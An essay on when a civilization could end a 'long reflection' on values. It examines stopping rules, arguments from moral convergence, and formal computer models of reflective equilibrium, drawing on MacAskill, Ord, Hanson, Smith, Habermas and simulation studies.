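# When Could a Civilization Declare Its Moral Deliberation Finished?

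## What is a long reflection, and why would it need a stopping rule?

The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity, safe from catastrophe, works out what is valuable before making irreversible decisions about the long-term future. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord place it within a longer plan, in which humanity first brings the risk of its own destruction close to zero, then deliberates, and only then commits to a particular kind of future, for instance by settling other star systems. A stopping rule is a condition, stated in advance, for ending the deliberation and acting on its conclusions. MacAskill and Ord have said much more about why humanity should start deliberating than about how it would know when to stop.

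Their case begins with past moral errors. Immanuel Kant was an early advocate of universal democracy, but he also thought that women had no place in civil society and that races differed in moral worth. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours used his example to introduce its interview with MacAskill in January 2018. MacAskill's own example was Aristotle, who thought hard about ethics all his life and defended slavery. He inferred that people today probably hold views just as bad. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects extracts from the interview in which MacAskill imagined ten billion people, with far more intelligence and empirical knowledge than anyone has now, spending 10,000 years debating what is of value. He compared them to a person who thinks for a few minutes before choosing a career.

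Later that year he suggested a much longer period, "perhaps a million years", in the Future of Life Institute's *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill* (2018). In the passages of *The Precipice* (2020) that MichaelA quotes, Ord guessed at centuries or more, during which ordinary life and most kinds of progress would carry on, and he offered the Renaissance as a model. *Long reflection*, a reference entry on the idea, lists further estimates between these two. The estimates differ by a factor of thousands, which is less surprising given that MacAskill compared the delay with the length of the future, and neither he nor Ord estimated how long any particular moral question takes to settle.

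MacAskill has since described the long reflection as one possible form of a broader idea, viatopia. His Forethought essay *Viatopia* (2026) defines this as a halfway stage at which society is already on course for a future close to the best possible one, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. He contrasts it with utopianism, which starts from a picture of the ideal society, and with the piecemeal approach of solving whichever problem is most urgent. Another form of viatopia might be a society that is rich, faces little catastrophic risk, coordinates well and makes decisions in ways that let better arguments win over time. The question of a stopping rule remains, because the members of such a society must at some point judge that they know enough to close off an option.

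### Two errors

People may make a moral mistake permanent if they end deliberation too early, but continuing too long means they bear the losses from delay without learning anything, and in the worst case they never stop waiting.

Ending the reflection early is dangerous because of lock-in, a decision or event that makes some later change of course impossible or extremely difficult. For example, because the universe is expanding and nothing travels faster than light, a fast enough probe eventually passes beyond the reach of anything sent after it. If the probe can copy itself, whoever launched it has settled the fate of distant galaxies. *For A Deep Reflection* (2026) restates the case for a long reflection and points out that a civilization that had spread through space a few hundred years ago might have taken slavery with it, and one that did so today might take factory farming.

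A civilization that picked the wrong moral theory and then built on a cosmic scale could do enormous harm while believing it was doing enormous good. *For A Deep Reflection* compares two theories of how to value a population. Totalism adds up everyone's welfare. Critical-level views add up how far each person's welfare is above or below some threshold, so a life below the threshold lowers the total. Suppose the threshold is 1 and a civilization creates a trillion minds, each with a welfare of 0.5. The value of that population is plus half a trillion under totalism and minus half a trillion under the critical-level view.

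Waiting also harms people. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020), Stocker points out that 10,000 years is about 500 generations, and doubts that they would give up gains of their own for people more distant from them in time than the builders of the pyramids are from people today. Resources also become unreachable during a delay, though slowly by human standards. *For A Deep Reflection* predicts that AI will shorten the process, with a few years of machine-assisted thought achieving more than a thousand years of unaided thought. That would make waiting less harmful, but people would still need a way to decide when to stop.

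Stopping too early looks worse than stopping too late. A society that has deliberated too long can still stop, and it loses only what it gave up by waiting, whereas a society that has locked in a mistake can't undo it. This is the main reason to lean towards more deliberation, and it is a good one as long as the society really can stop.

### Ending inquiry, acting, and making it irreversible

Talk of "finishing" the reflection conflates three acts: ending inquiry, which means no longer looking for reasons to change one's mind; acting on a conclusion; and making the results irreversible. A country that bans factory farming acts on a moral conclusion, but its citizens can keep arguing about animals and repeal the ban if they decide it was a mistake. A civilization that launches self-replicating probes does something irreversible even if its philosophers keep arguing. A civilization could also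 end inquiry without acting, out of boredom or exhaustion.

Ord's version partly separates reaching a final answer from being ready to act. In the passages that MichaelA quotes, the ultimate aim is a final answer about the best kind of future, but humanity can act before it has one. It has to be "sufficiently confident in the broad shape" of its aim before each step that could lock in much of what follows. Ord also suggests intermediate arrangements. A society might require a large supermajority before anyone may take an option that closes off many others, or bind itself as constitutions do, with terms that later generations can change only with difficulty.

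The amount of evidence needed to satisfy a stopping rule should depend on what happens when people apply it. Reasons that modestly favor a reversible policy are enough to adopt it. An irreversible policy needs much stronger support. Hardly anything would justify forbidding further thought, since further thought takes few resources and might still help with unresolved questions.

The line between reversible and irreversible choices is less sharp than this suggests. The economist Robin Hanson observes in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021) that many small choices, made by different people in the same direction, add up within a few decades to changes that are extremely hard to undo. Nobody votes on such a change, and there may be no moment when a stopping rule would apply.

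### What the deliberators might be looking for

Whether people have deliberated enough depends partly on what they are trying to find. Moral realists think there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks or wants. Antirealists deny this. Some, called subjectivists, hold that what a person ought to do depends on what that person wants, or would want with better information and clearer thought. Others, called error theorists, hold that every claim about what is good or what anyone ought to do is false.

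Few people who have studied the question are certain of the answer, so their views are more naturally described as credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities between 0 and 1. In the interview with the Future of Life Institute, MacAskill put his credence in error theory at about one half. Of the remaining views, he found a robust form of realism the most attractive and gave less weight to subjectivism. He also argued that error theory should not affect decisions, because if nothing matters, no choice can turn out badly.

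On a realist view, a whole civilization could reach lasting agreement and still be wrong, so it needs some reason to think that its way of deliberating leads towards the truth. A subjectivist asks instead whether people have arrived at what they would want on full consideration, and two people may properly reach different answers. There is a case for deliberating on either view, since people can misjudge their own values even if values are subjective. But the two views imply different conditions for stopping, and a civilization that is unsure about realism would want conditions that make sense on both.

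A civilization would also want a stopping rule whose conditions it can meet. MacAskill thought people would be unlikely to reach a credence of 1 in any moral view, even after a long deliberation. If he is right, deliberation would never end under a rule that requires certainty.

### A first list of endpoints

A July 2023 proposal directly addresses when to stop and lists the possible endpoints roughly from most to least satisfying.

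1. **Confident agreement.** Humanity settles on one moral view, or on a set of compatible views, with high confidence both that they are true and that it knows how to put them into practice. If realism is correct, this would mean that people had found all the moral facts that anyone can know. If it is not, certain views might still seem so compelling to most people after long reflection that nearly everyone came to hold them.
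2. **Different but compatible views.** People do not come to share a view, but their views do not rule one another out. They then negotiate a common framework within which each group can pursue its own conception of the good, with a fallback that everyone accepted beforehand in case the negotiation fails.
3. **Neither.** The proposal treats this as perhaps the likeliest outcome and the one that most needs preparation. On some moral views a delay in settling space is very costly, so the parties should make sure from the start that the reflection is temporary.

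A time limit is the obvious choice for the third case, but nobody can say in advance how long is long enough. The proposal therefore adds a measure of how much people are still changing their minds in response to new information and each other's arguments, and the reflection continues as long as they are. Two further checks are how much technological progress still lies ahead and whether people have answered certain key questions, such as those about cosmology and consciousness. If the reflection ends without a settlement, a compromise agreed in advance takes effect, such as dividing resources between groups or giving control to whichever coalition wins under a voting system chosen earlier.

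These conditions test different things. Confident agreement depends on what people believe and how strong their reasons are. The measure of updating tracks only whether views are changing, and people can stop changing their views while they still disagree or are all mistaken. A time limit tests neither, but it is certain to be reached. The proposal gives no numbers for any of them, including what share of people must agree, how confident they must be, and how long their views must stay the same.

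The proposal describes the second endpoint as a "reflective equilibrium", but philosophers normally use that term for the state of a single person whose judgments about cases and general principles fit together after mutual adjustment. Two people who have each reached that state may or may not be able to live with each other's conclusions. "Compatible" is also ambiguous, because two views may contradict each other about what is good and still be easy to satisfy together if the universe is large enough for both.

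### A pause that might never end

In *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*, Hanson objects that preventing practically irreversible change for centuries would take far stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics, and would amount to a world government. People who grew up under it would get used to a static world of value discussion, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending the arrangement required a strong consensus, any small group could keep it going, possibly forever.

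Stocker had raised a related worry that the philosophers of a long reflection might defend their own society's arrangements, as Aristotle defended the slavery on which his society depended. He asks why they would ever want to end the reflection. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* (2022) adds that restrictions on material progress could damage people's rationality and their capacity for moral progress. If so, people would become worse at deciding anything as the pause went on, including whether to end it.

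Ord thinks Hanson is attacking a straw man. In replies to the computer engineer Wei Dai under Dai's essay *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), he says that neither he nor MacAskill proposed banning all new technology until the reflection is complete. They would delay only radical steps, such as superintelligence or the spread of humanity through the galaxy, and would adopt each one once they judged it worth adopting. This answers much of the complaint about a frozen world but less of the complaint about the veto. Ord himself has suggested requiring supermajorities for options that close off others, and a supermajority rule lets a minority block changes even if it applies only to the largest ones.

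A better answer to the veto is to set an expiry date from the start, so that the pause ends by default if people fail to agree. Suppose ending the pause takes a two-thirds vote. A minority of slightly more than a third can then keep it going indefinitely. If the pause instead lapses on a fixed date unless two thirds vote to extend it, the same minority can block an extension but can no longer prolong the pause.

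But an expiry date increases the risk of the opposite error, stopping too early, because those who want to act need only wait for the date to arrive. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai worries that humanity might choose to end the process early out of collective overconfidence. With an expiry date, the process could end too early without anyone choosing to end it. Someone would also have to enforce the date, and a government strong enough to hold back every would-be coloniser for centuries could probably cancel it. Ord would rather not give the process a formal structure, since attempts to formalise it might increase the chance of getting stuck. That weakens the institution Hanson fears, but it also leaves nobody with clear authority to apply a stopping rule.

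## What would have to converge, and why would that justify stopping?

Most proposals for ending the long reflection rely on convergence, in which people's views move towards one another until they agree and remain in agreement. But people who agree about what to do may disagree about why, or may not want to do it. These proposals also need a further argument for why agreement of any kind would settle a moral question.

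### What can converge

People's moral beliefs can converge even if their motives don't. Many people, for example, believe they ought to give money to charity but don't give any. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) asks whether most people with power would come to hold an accurate view of what makes the future good and also want to act on it. One reason it gives for doubt is that the correct view, if there is one, would probably strike most people as alien. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who grounds morality in discussion, accepts in *Communicative Ethics* (1998) that his own theory has a similar gap between belief and motive, since people can agree that there is no good reason to act otherwise and still act otherwise.

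People can agree on policies without sharing the same values. In the interview that MichaelA quotes, MacAskill hoped for a "convergent goal" that people with very different values could all support, and he proposed the long reflection as that goal. Hedonists think that wellbeing consists in pleasure, and preference theorists think that it consists in getting what one wants. As Forethought points out, both favor good physical health, though neither values it for its own sake. Their agreement may not last once technology makes much more specific goals achievable. Hedonists might then aim for undifferentiated bliss in minds with hardly any preferences left, which preference theorists could consider worse than an ordinary life. A civilization that stopped deliberating as soon as everyone supported the same policies could miss this disagreement.

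Agreement on a verdict is weaker than agreement on the reasons for it, because people with different reasons may disagree about the next case. Agreement on the verdict alone may still be enough for a single decision, and it can even be stronger evidence for that verdict, since people who reach it for different reasons are less likely to have made the same mistake.

Desires are harder to compare. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, describes two people dividing a cake. If both want the same person to have the larger slice, they want the same outcome, but if each wants it for himself, their desires have the same form and can't both be satisfied. Similarly, if everyone in a civilization wanted galaxies of their own, their desires would have converged in form without settling who gets which galaxies. Sobel also warns that people can nearly always find something vague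 enough to agree on, such as the desire to live a good life. A stopping rule therefore has to specify how detailed the agreement must be. Otherwise, its supporters can answer every disagreement by pointing to a vaguer desire that everyone shares.

### Stability and agreement

One person's views can settle over time, as they do in reflective equilibrium, without coming closer to anyone else's. Stability and agreement can also occur separately in a group. The group's views are stable when their distribution no longer changes much, and its members agree when a stated share of them hold the same view at a given time.

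| | The distribution is stable | The distribution is changing |
|---|---|---|
| People agree | Nearly everyone has held the same view for centuries. | Everyone agrees this year, after a frightening accident, and the group divides again the next. |
| People disagree | Sixty per cent favor settling space and forty per cent oppose it, as their great-grandparents did. | Each side grows and shrinks as new arguments appear. |

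The deliberation could end during a passing mood if the stopping rule tests only for agreement, or in a permanent split if it tests only for stability. A stable split can also hide changes of mind. Suppose that in a group of 100 people, 60 favor settling space and 40 oppose it, and each year ten people from each side switch. A yearly poll would show the same totals, although a fifth of the group had found some reason to switch. Someone would have to track individuals to learn whether arguments are still changing people's minds.

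### Why agreement might justify stopping

Suppose that people do agree, in their beliefs and for a long time. There are at least three ways to argue from this to stopping. The evidential argument treats agreement as a sign of truth:

1. The question has a right answer, which does not depend on what the deliberators think.
2. Deliberators like these are much more likely to agree on an answer if it is right than if it is wrong.
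3. They agree.
4. So their answer is probably right. If it is probable enough, further deliberation is not worth its cost.

Jury theorems are one way to make the second premise precise. They calculate how reliable a majority is when its members judge independently. The philosopher Michael Smith made an informal argument of this kind in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He observed that moral argument tends to bring people to agree, and he thought the best explanation was that they were converging on moral truths that are far from obvious.

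The constitutive argument treats agreement as what makes a conclusion right:

1. A conclusion is right if and because suitably placed people would agree on it.
2. These deliberators are suitably placed.
3. They agree.
4. So their conclusion is right, and they have nothing left to discover about whether it is.

*The Moral Problem* also contains a view of this kind. *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (Smith, 2024) restates it as the claim that something is desirable in itself if and only if everyone would want it were their beliefs and desires immune to reasoned criticism. Habermas holds that a moral norm is valid only if everyone it concerns could accept it as participants in a discussion. In his view, reasoned agreement on factual questions only points to the truth, while agreement on moral norms also helps to make them valid. MacAskill described a related view, constructivism, to the Future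 of Life Institute. It holds that the correct morality is the best systematization of people's moral beliefs and intuitions, much as a grammar systematizes their sense of what sounds right.

The legitimacy argument concerns authority and leaves truth aside:

1. A decision has authority over people who have freely accepted it.
2. The people whom this decision binds have freely accepted it.
3. So they may act on it and hold one another to it, even if it turns out to be mistaken.

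Habermas includes something like this in his account when he says that people author the norms that bind them. But he requires them to accept a norm because the reasons for it convince them, and he distinguishes this from a contract that each party signs for its own advantage. The legitimacy argument requires less, since a bargain between groups that still think each other wrong could satisfy it.

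### When schools produce the agreement

Suppose a government wants to fill the reachable galaxies with very simple, very happy minds. It designs every school's curriculum to convince children that this is the best possible future. Three generations later, 98 per cent of adults believe it. The figure has not changed for fifty years, and nobody threatens the dissenters.

The evidential argument fails here because its second premise is false. Suppose that under an ordinary education there is a 60 per cent chance that the population would agree on this view if it is right, and a 10 per cent chance if it is wrong. Someone who began with a credence of 50 per cent should raise it to about 86 per cent on learning that people agree. Under the designed curriculum, the chance of agreement is the same either way, so the credence should stay at 50 per cent. The view may still be right. If the government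 chose it after careful inquiry, that choice is some evidence for it, but the population's agreement adds no further evidence.

Sobel makes a similar objection to Smith's argument from history. Much of the moral agreement that people have reached came from factual or logical errors, from a shared moral education, from speakers who persuaded for reasons other than the strength of their case, or from arguments aimed at people in no position to object. Smith also endorsed the philosopher Derek Parfit's claim that religious belief had held back the free development of moral reasoning. If so, Sobel replies, past agreement that rested on religion can't count in Smith's favor. Smith needs a series of cases in which people from radically different cultures came to agree for good reasons.

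The legitimacy argument is harder to assess in this case. The adults accepted the plan without being coerced. Every upbringing shapes what people later accept, so if that were enough to invalidate consent, nobody's consent would count. A more useful test is whether they would still accept the plan after learning how they came to accept it. The government could publish its reasons for designing the curriculum, give dissenters a place in the schools, and hold a vote twenty years later. Continued acceptance would then carry more authority, but it would add less to the evidence that the plan is good, because many voters would still be reasoning from premises the old curriculum taught them.

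### Steering the agreement

The same case raises the main objection to the constitutive argument. If agreement makes a conclusion right, then whoever controls what people agree on can make any conclusion right, and the government in the example has made its favorite future the best one. Sobel says agreement among actual humans can't be what matters, "as if we could make ourselves right by killing dissenters".

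Defenders of the constitutive view reply that the agreement that counts is the one people would reach under ideal conditions. For Habermas, these conditions include hearing every relevant contribution and being moved only by the better argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* explains his distinction between communicative action, which aims at agreement through reasons, and strategic action, which aims at influencing others to get what one wants. A government that designs a curriculum to produce support for its plan is acting strategically, so the agreement it gets is the wrong kind.

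Smith goes further. He imagines that everyone alive wants only as much pleasure in the world as possible, and would still want it after making their desires as coherent as they could. He argues that this agreement would still be an accident, because people might have wanted something else. Rightness therefore depends on what every possible being would want if its desires were immune to reasoned criticism, which no government can alter by changing its schools.

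This answers the objection as long as someone can describe the ideal conditions without assuming which conclusions are right. Smith now thinks he failed to do this. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each consider the other's premises, find grounds for rejecting them, and reach a reflective equilibrium. Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon does not. To show that ideal reasoners would converge, Smith had to explain why at least one of them was not an ideal reasoner. In *The Moral Problem* he proposed to exclude anyone guilty of group-think or intellectual arrogance, but he concedes he never defined either without presupposing what ideal reasoners would conclude. He now tries to derive moral requirements from what it is to be an agent, an approach that would not have to start from convergence in people's moral opinions.

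The graduates of the government's schools are a practical case of this difficulty. An outsider can object to censored libraries or penalties for dissent without taking any view on the galaxies. But the graduates might later read everything, argue freely and still keep their opinion, because the curriculum gave them the premises by which they judge all the arguments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* notes that people can have the ability, opportunity and desire to judge correctly and still be confident in a gross mistake. A procedural standard can rule out crude steering much more easily than steering that works through people's starting points.

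Sobel also denies that reasons require convergence. If fully rational people failed to converge, Smith's original view would imply that nobody had a reason to avoid pain, which Sobel finds hard to take seriously. He instead defends a subjectivist view of reasons, on which each person could finish deliberating separately, and requiring everyone to agree before stopping might delay them for no purpose.

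### What each argument demands of a stopping rule

Under the evidential argument, a stopping rule has to take account of how the agreement arose. The people who agree must have started with different views, schools and traditions, and there must be some reason to think that arguments brought them together. The agreement doesn't have to be unanimous. Agreement among 80 per cent of people from several independent traditions could be better evidence than agreement among 98 per cent of people who were all taught the same lessons.

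The constitutive argument, in Smith's version, is far more demanding than the evidential one. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* points out that his condition appears to require unanimity about how people would want to behave if they were fully rational, so one fully rational holdout would defeat it. Because the condition covers every possible rational being, no vote could show that a civilization had met it. Actual agreement could at most be evidence of what ideal people would agree on. Anyone applying the rule would therefore need both a description of the ideal conditions and the same information about how the agreement arose that the evidential argument requires.

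Habermas's version gives little support to ending inquiry for good. He holds that anyone who claims a statement is true must defend it against all future objections, and he treats the rightness of norms as analogous to truth. People could act on a norm they had agreed on, but they would still have to answer anyone who challenged it later.

The legitimacy argument depends on actual acceptance by the people whom the decision binds. They can accept it for different reasons, and a fair procedure might allow fewer than all of them to decide. But an irreversible decision about the long-term future mostly binds people who don't yet exist, and the living can't accept it for them. Others it affects can't accept anything. Forethought gives the example of chickens, which humans slaughter at a rate of about 200 million a day, and adds that people may one day design digital minds that never complain about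 their servitude. Agreement among the living therefore gives more authority to a policy that later generations can repeal than to one they can't.

### If people never converge

If agreement can be evidence of moral truth, then a lack of agreement can be evidence that there is none to find. In a 2018 interview with the Future of Life Institute, MacAskill hoped that very well-informed people with a vast amount of time to reflect would converge on the correct moral view, if there is one. If they didn't, he would become more doubtful that there is a fact of the matter.

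Suppose, for illustration, that such people would have a 70 per cent chance of converging if there are moral truths and a 20 per cent chance if there are none. Someone who began 50 per cent confident that there are moral truths should lower that to about 27 per cent if they fail to converge. The size of the change depends on how favorable the conditions were. Disagreement today is much weaker evidence against moral truths, because few people have reflected for long. Two governments with rival curricula could also keep a population divided forever, whether or not there are moral truths.

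It also matters whether people failed to converge in their moral beliefs or in their motivation to act on them. Forethought argues that if realism is true, people are more likely to end up with the same moral beliefs but less likely to want to act on them, because morality may require things they never wanted. A society whose members shared moral beliefs but ignored them would therefore not count against realism. Persistent disagreement in belief is more of a problem, but only for some realists. Smith accepts that on some versions of realism, even ideal reasoners might not converge. He thinks that those who ground morality in reason, as he does, should reject such versions, since moral facts hidden from ideal reasoners could not help people get along by freely doing what they have reason to do.

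If a civilization deliberated for a very long time under good conditions and remained divided, it would have less reason to expect that more deliberation would reveal one answer for everyone. Its members might still have more to learn about their own values, and they would still have to decide what to do with the galaxies.

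## Would people who each reach reflective equilibrium agree with one another?

Smith's two philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, each reached a reflective equilibrium and still disagreed. If this happens often, a civilization in which everyone has reasoned well could stay as divided as it was at the start. For decades philosophers argued about how often it would happen, but they had no exact description of the method. Since 2021 two groups of researchers have turned the method into computer programs and counted the different equilibria the programs produce.

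### How the method works

Nelson Goodman described the basic idea of reflective equilibrium in the 1950s for rules of inference. People adjust the rules and the inferences they accept to fit each other. John Rawls applied this to morality in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts from her considered judgments, those she makes when she is reasonably well informed, calm, and has nothing to gain or lose from the answer. She then looks for general principles that account for them. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, she revises whichever she finds less convincing. Any judgment may have to be given up, and Rawls called even firm convictions, such as the wrongness of religious intolerance, "provisional fixed points".

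In the narrow version of the method, a person looks for principles that match the judgments she already has and only smooths out irregularities. In the wide version, which Rawls and Norman Daniels favored, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories from fields such as psychology and economics. Daniels added that a background theory needs some support of its own. If someone denies free will only because this fits her view that punishment is wrong, her denial adds nothing to the case against punishment. Ideally, a person using the wide version would consider every plausible principle and every relevant argument, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Rawls doubted anyone could do this.

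### Two rounds of adjustment

Suppose Maya believes that people should always do whatever produces the most total welfare. She also judges that a surgeon must not kill one healthy patient to save five others with his organs, although her principle seems to require it. She is more confident about the surgeon than about the principle, so in the first round of adjustment she amends the principle to require people to produce as much welfare as possible without killing anyone.

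In the second round, she applies the new principle to an empty galaxy. People could settle it with a billion humans who have rich lives, or with a far larger number of simple minds, each only slightly happy, whose total welfare would be greater. Neither option involves killing, so her principle favors the simple minds. She judges that the billion humans would be better. Then she reads about how badly people grasp very large numbers, decides that this explains her judgment, and gives it up. Her principle now fits her remaining judgments.

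Her brother Tom starts with the same views and makes the same first adjustment. He reads the same research, but he still thinks the billion human beings would be better, so he amends the principle again to rank futures by average welfare. He is now in equilibrium too. Neither has misapplied the method, yet they agreed about the galaxy before they reflected and disagree about it now.

### When could a group stop?

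A group could stop deliberating under a rule based on reflective equilibrium when it meets two conditions:

1. No member has an internal reason to revise. Given everything she believes and every argument she has considered, no change to her judgments or principles would make them fit together better by her own standards.
2. The equilibria match. Each member's equilibrium has the same content as everyone else's.

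Maya and Tom have each reached reflective equilibrium, but they disagree with each other. The members of a group can also agree without having reached reflective equilibrium, if they haven't noticed that some of their shared views contradict others.

In his later work, Rawls requires people to agree on only part of their moral views. *Political Liberalism* (1993) calls an equilibrium "general" if everyone's considered judgments affirm the same conception of justice, and "full" if it is both general and wide. Utilitarians, Kantians and religious believers might each accept that conception for their own reasons and still disagree about everything else. Rawls calls this an overlapping consensus. In a civilization about to settle the galaxy, the agreement would have to include what to put there.

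The first condition also covers only the arguments that people have considered so far, so a new argument could later give someone a reason to revise her views.

### A formal model

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, wrote the method down as rules that a computer can follow. A topic is a fixed list of sentences and their negations, together with the logical relations between them. A person's commitments are the sentences she accepts. Her theory is a consistent set of sentences from the same list, which serve as her principles. The model scores the combination in three respects:

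- **Account** is how closely the implications of the theory match the commitments.
- **Systematicity** is higher when fewer principles imply more sentences.
- **Faithfulness** is how well the current commitments preserve the initial ones. Adding new commitments does not lower it.

The overall score is a weighted sum, Z = αA × account + αS × systematicity + αF × faithfulness, with weights that add up to 1. The person first keeps her commitments fixed and chooses the theory with the highest score. Then she keeps that theory fixed and chooses the commitments with the highest score. She alternates until neither step changes anything, breaking ties at random. No step can lower the score and the number of combinations is finite, so she always reaches a stopping point.

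Freivogel (2023) gives a small example in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* A person starts with three judgments: a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages from rioters, a bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one worker instead of five, and a bystander must not push a man off a bridge to stop the trolley. The principle that one must not kill someone to save five others implies the first and third judgments but contradicts the second. With weights of 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, the person adopts the principle and decides that the bystander must not divert the trolley. This position scores about 0.99, while keeping all three judgments and using them as her principles would have scored about 0.91.

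The result depends on the weights. If they are 0.50 for account, 0.05 for systematicity and 0.45 for faithfulness, the same formulas lead her to keep all three judgments.

People with identical starting points can also reach different equilibria when options tie. In one case from Beisbart and colleagues, a person has five commitments and can choose between two principles that contradict each other. Each principle accounts for three of the five commitments, and the situation is otherwise symmetrical. Both resulting equilibria get the highest possible score, and a random choice determines which one she reaches.

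### More agreement, but no single answer

Freivogel ran the model on 13,000 randomly generated topics of seven sentences each. He gave each topic two random sets of initial commitments, as if two people with different views were reflecting on it separately. He counted only the strictest kind of equilibrium, in which the score is the highest possible and the theory implies all of the commitments and nothing else. About half of the 26,000 starting points led to at least one such equilibrium.

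Most of those starting points, 10,440 out of 13,621, led to only one equilibrium. Pairs of people agreed much less often. Of the 2,444 pairs in which each person had exactly one possible equilibrium, 648 (about 27 per cent) had the same one.

Freivogel also used a weaker test, which a pair passed if their views could be combined without contradiction. About 7 per cent of pairs passed before reflection and 31 per cent afterwards. But 17 per cent of the pairs whose views were compatible at the start ended with incompatible ones.

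For a second set of simulations, he took 30 topics and ran the model from every possible starting point, 2,186 for each topic. In the median topic, 870 starting points led to an equilibrium of the strict kind, but only to about 22 different ones. Reflection therefore ruled out most combinations of views, which answers the critics who feared that the method would let people justify any set of views they liked. But it did not settle any single question for everyone, because in all 30 topics every sentence appeared in at least one equilibrium and its negation in another.

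### Ten people who rarely agree

Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a different model, in which ten simulated people work through cases one at a time. Each case has five yes-or-no features, so there are 32 possible cases. A person's principle consists of a central case and a tolerance, which is how far other cases can differ from the central one and still fall under the principle. Some cases come with an intuition that the person should accept or reject them. When an intuition conflicts with her principle, she can change the central case, change the tolerance, suppress the intuition, or postpone the case. She can never reverse an earlier verdict.

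The program guarantees that each person reaches an equilibrium. Excluding the trivial principles that cover everything or nothing, there are 128 possible equilibria, so two people who chose among them at random would agree less than 1 per cent of the time.

When the ten people started from different principles and had little else in common, they ended up in close to ten different equilibria. They agreed more if they started from the same principle, but less as the number of intuitions grew, since every conflict between an intuition and a principle is another chance for two people to respond differently. They came close to a shared equilibrium only when they also met the cases in the same order, had the same proportion of intuitive cases, ranked the features the same way, and tended to resolve conflicts alike. Even people who had started from the same principle usually ended with principles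 that did not overlap substantially.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter deliberately made individual equilibrium easy to reach, and they infer that real people who reflect separately would do no better. The inference is reasonable, but few people reflect separately.

### Why the models give different results

| | Freivogel | Baumgaertner and Lassiter |
|---|---|---|
| People compared | Two | Ten |
| Test of agreement | Identical, compatible or similar views | Identical principles and verdicts |
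| What a person considers | The whole topic at once | One case at a time |
| Earlier judgments | Open to revision | Permanent |
| Preference for simple, wide-ranging principles | Yes | No |

Some of the difference comes from how agreement is tested. If agreement means identical views, most of Freivogel's pairs also fail to agree, and adding eight more people to each pair would make agreement even rarer.

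The rest comes from how the simulated people reason. Freivogel attributes the gain in agreement to systematicity. Few theories are both simple and wide in scope, so people who want such a theory have few to choose from. Further simulations support this, because the share of compatible outcomes was low when systematicity had little weight and high when it had a lot. In the ten-person model, nobody prefers a principle for its simplicity. Verdicts are also permanent, so an early choice can rule out a principle for good, and small differences between people accumulate.

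Real moral reflection probably falls somewhere between the two, because people meet cases one at a time but can reopen old ones. A civilization that wanted its people to agree could encourage them to reopen old cases and to look for simple principles. But if the moral truth is complicated, a shared taste for simplicity would lead people to agree on something false.

The models show that people can start from the same point, apply the method without error, and still end up in different places, but these percentages are not forecasts. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (Freivogel and Cacean 2024) tested four variants of the Beisbart model and found that the results depended so heavily on the number of sentences and the weights that it could draw no general conclusion about how well the variants perform.

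In both models people reflect alone, without exchanging arguments. Unlike people in probabilistic models of belief exchange, they do not treat one another's opinions as evidence. *Precedent and interpersonal convergence in the method of reflective equilibrium* presents a model closely related to the ten-person one, but lets people follow precedents that others have set, much as judges do. It compares four networks, from one with no contact to one in which everyone is connected. More connections made a single equilibrium more likely but did not guarantee it. Agreement of this kind may also depend on who happened to decide a case first.

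### A whole society in equilibrium

Rawls argued that a full equilibrium was possible in a free society, but he did not try to show that it was likely. In *Overlapping consensus in pluralist societies*, a study from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, Lohse (2024) used a variant of the Beisbart model to study what would make it more likely. In this variant, people change one sentence at a time because no one could compare every possible set of commitments. A topic of only 20 sentences and their negations allows about 3.5 billion sets.

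Each simulated society had twelve everyday moral judgments, four comprehensive doctrines such as a religious ethic or utilitarianism, and one political conception of justice. People started with views only on the everyday judgments. Lohse varied how the doctrines related to the political conception and ran 70,000 simulations to see how often a person came to accept that conception.

On average, people accepted the conception in 34.7 per cent of runs. The figure was 74.5 per cent when all four doctrines implied the conception, and zero when all four contradicted it or all four were neutral. This fits Rawls's assumption that people's doctrines must support the conception, not merely be compatible with it.

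The overall average means little, because it includes societies in which rejecting a doctrine logically commits a person to the political conception. Lohse could not think of a real example of this relation, and without it the average falls to 10.8 per cent. The result for neutral doctrines follows from the design, because the everyday judgments had no direct connection to the political conception. A person whose doctrine had no bearing on the conception therefore had no reason to accept it. Lohse proposes adding political judgments that the conception could explain by itself. He also proposes adding rival conceptions, which would probably make agreement harder.

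These rates are for individuals, and a society's chances depend on how many people have to agree. Suppose each of ten people independently has a 74.5 per cent chance of accepting the conception. All ten would accept it only about 5 per cent of the time, but at least seven would about 76 per cent of the time. A stopping rule that requires every equilibrium to match could therefore fail in a society where most people agree.

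### Does the method preserve prejudice?

Critics of reflective equilibrium, including Richard Brandt, Richard Hare and Peter Singer, object that considered judgments may be mere prejudices, and that making them coherent does not make them credible. Singer points out that many people would divert a runaway trolley but would not push a man off a bridge to stop it. He thinks this is because humans evolved strong emotional reactions to the kinds of violence possible in the distant past, and that how long a way of killing has been available has no moral significance.

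Defenders reply that the wide version of the method already allows for this. Singer's explanation is a background theory like any other, so a person who finds it convincing can revise her judgment about the bridge. Michael DePaul's version even allows a complete moral conversion.

This shows that people can reason their way out of a prejudice, but only if something else they believe counts against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone with far-right convictions who also feels some attraction to equality and liberty, though without much confidence. Rawls would let people discard judgments they hold hesitantly, but in this case that would remove the beliefs most likely to change the person's mind. A civilization worried about its own prejudices should therefore include hesitant judgments in its deliberation.

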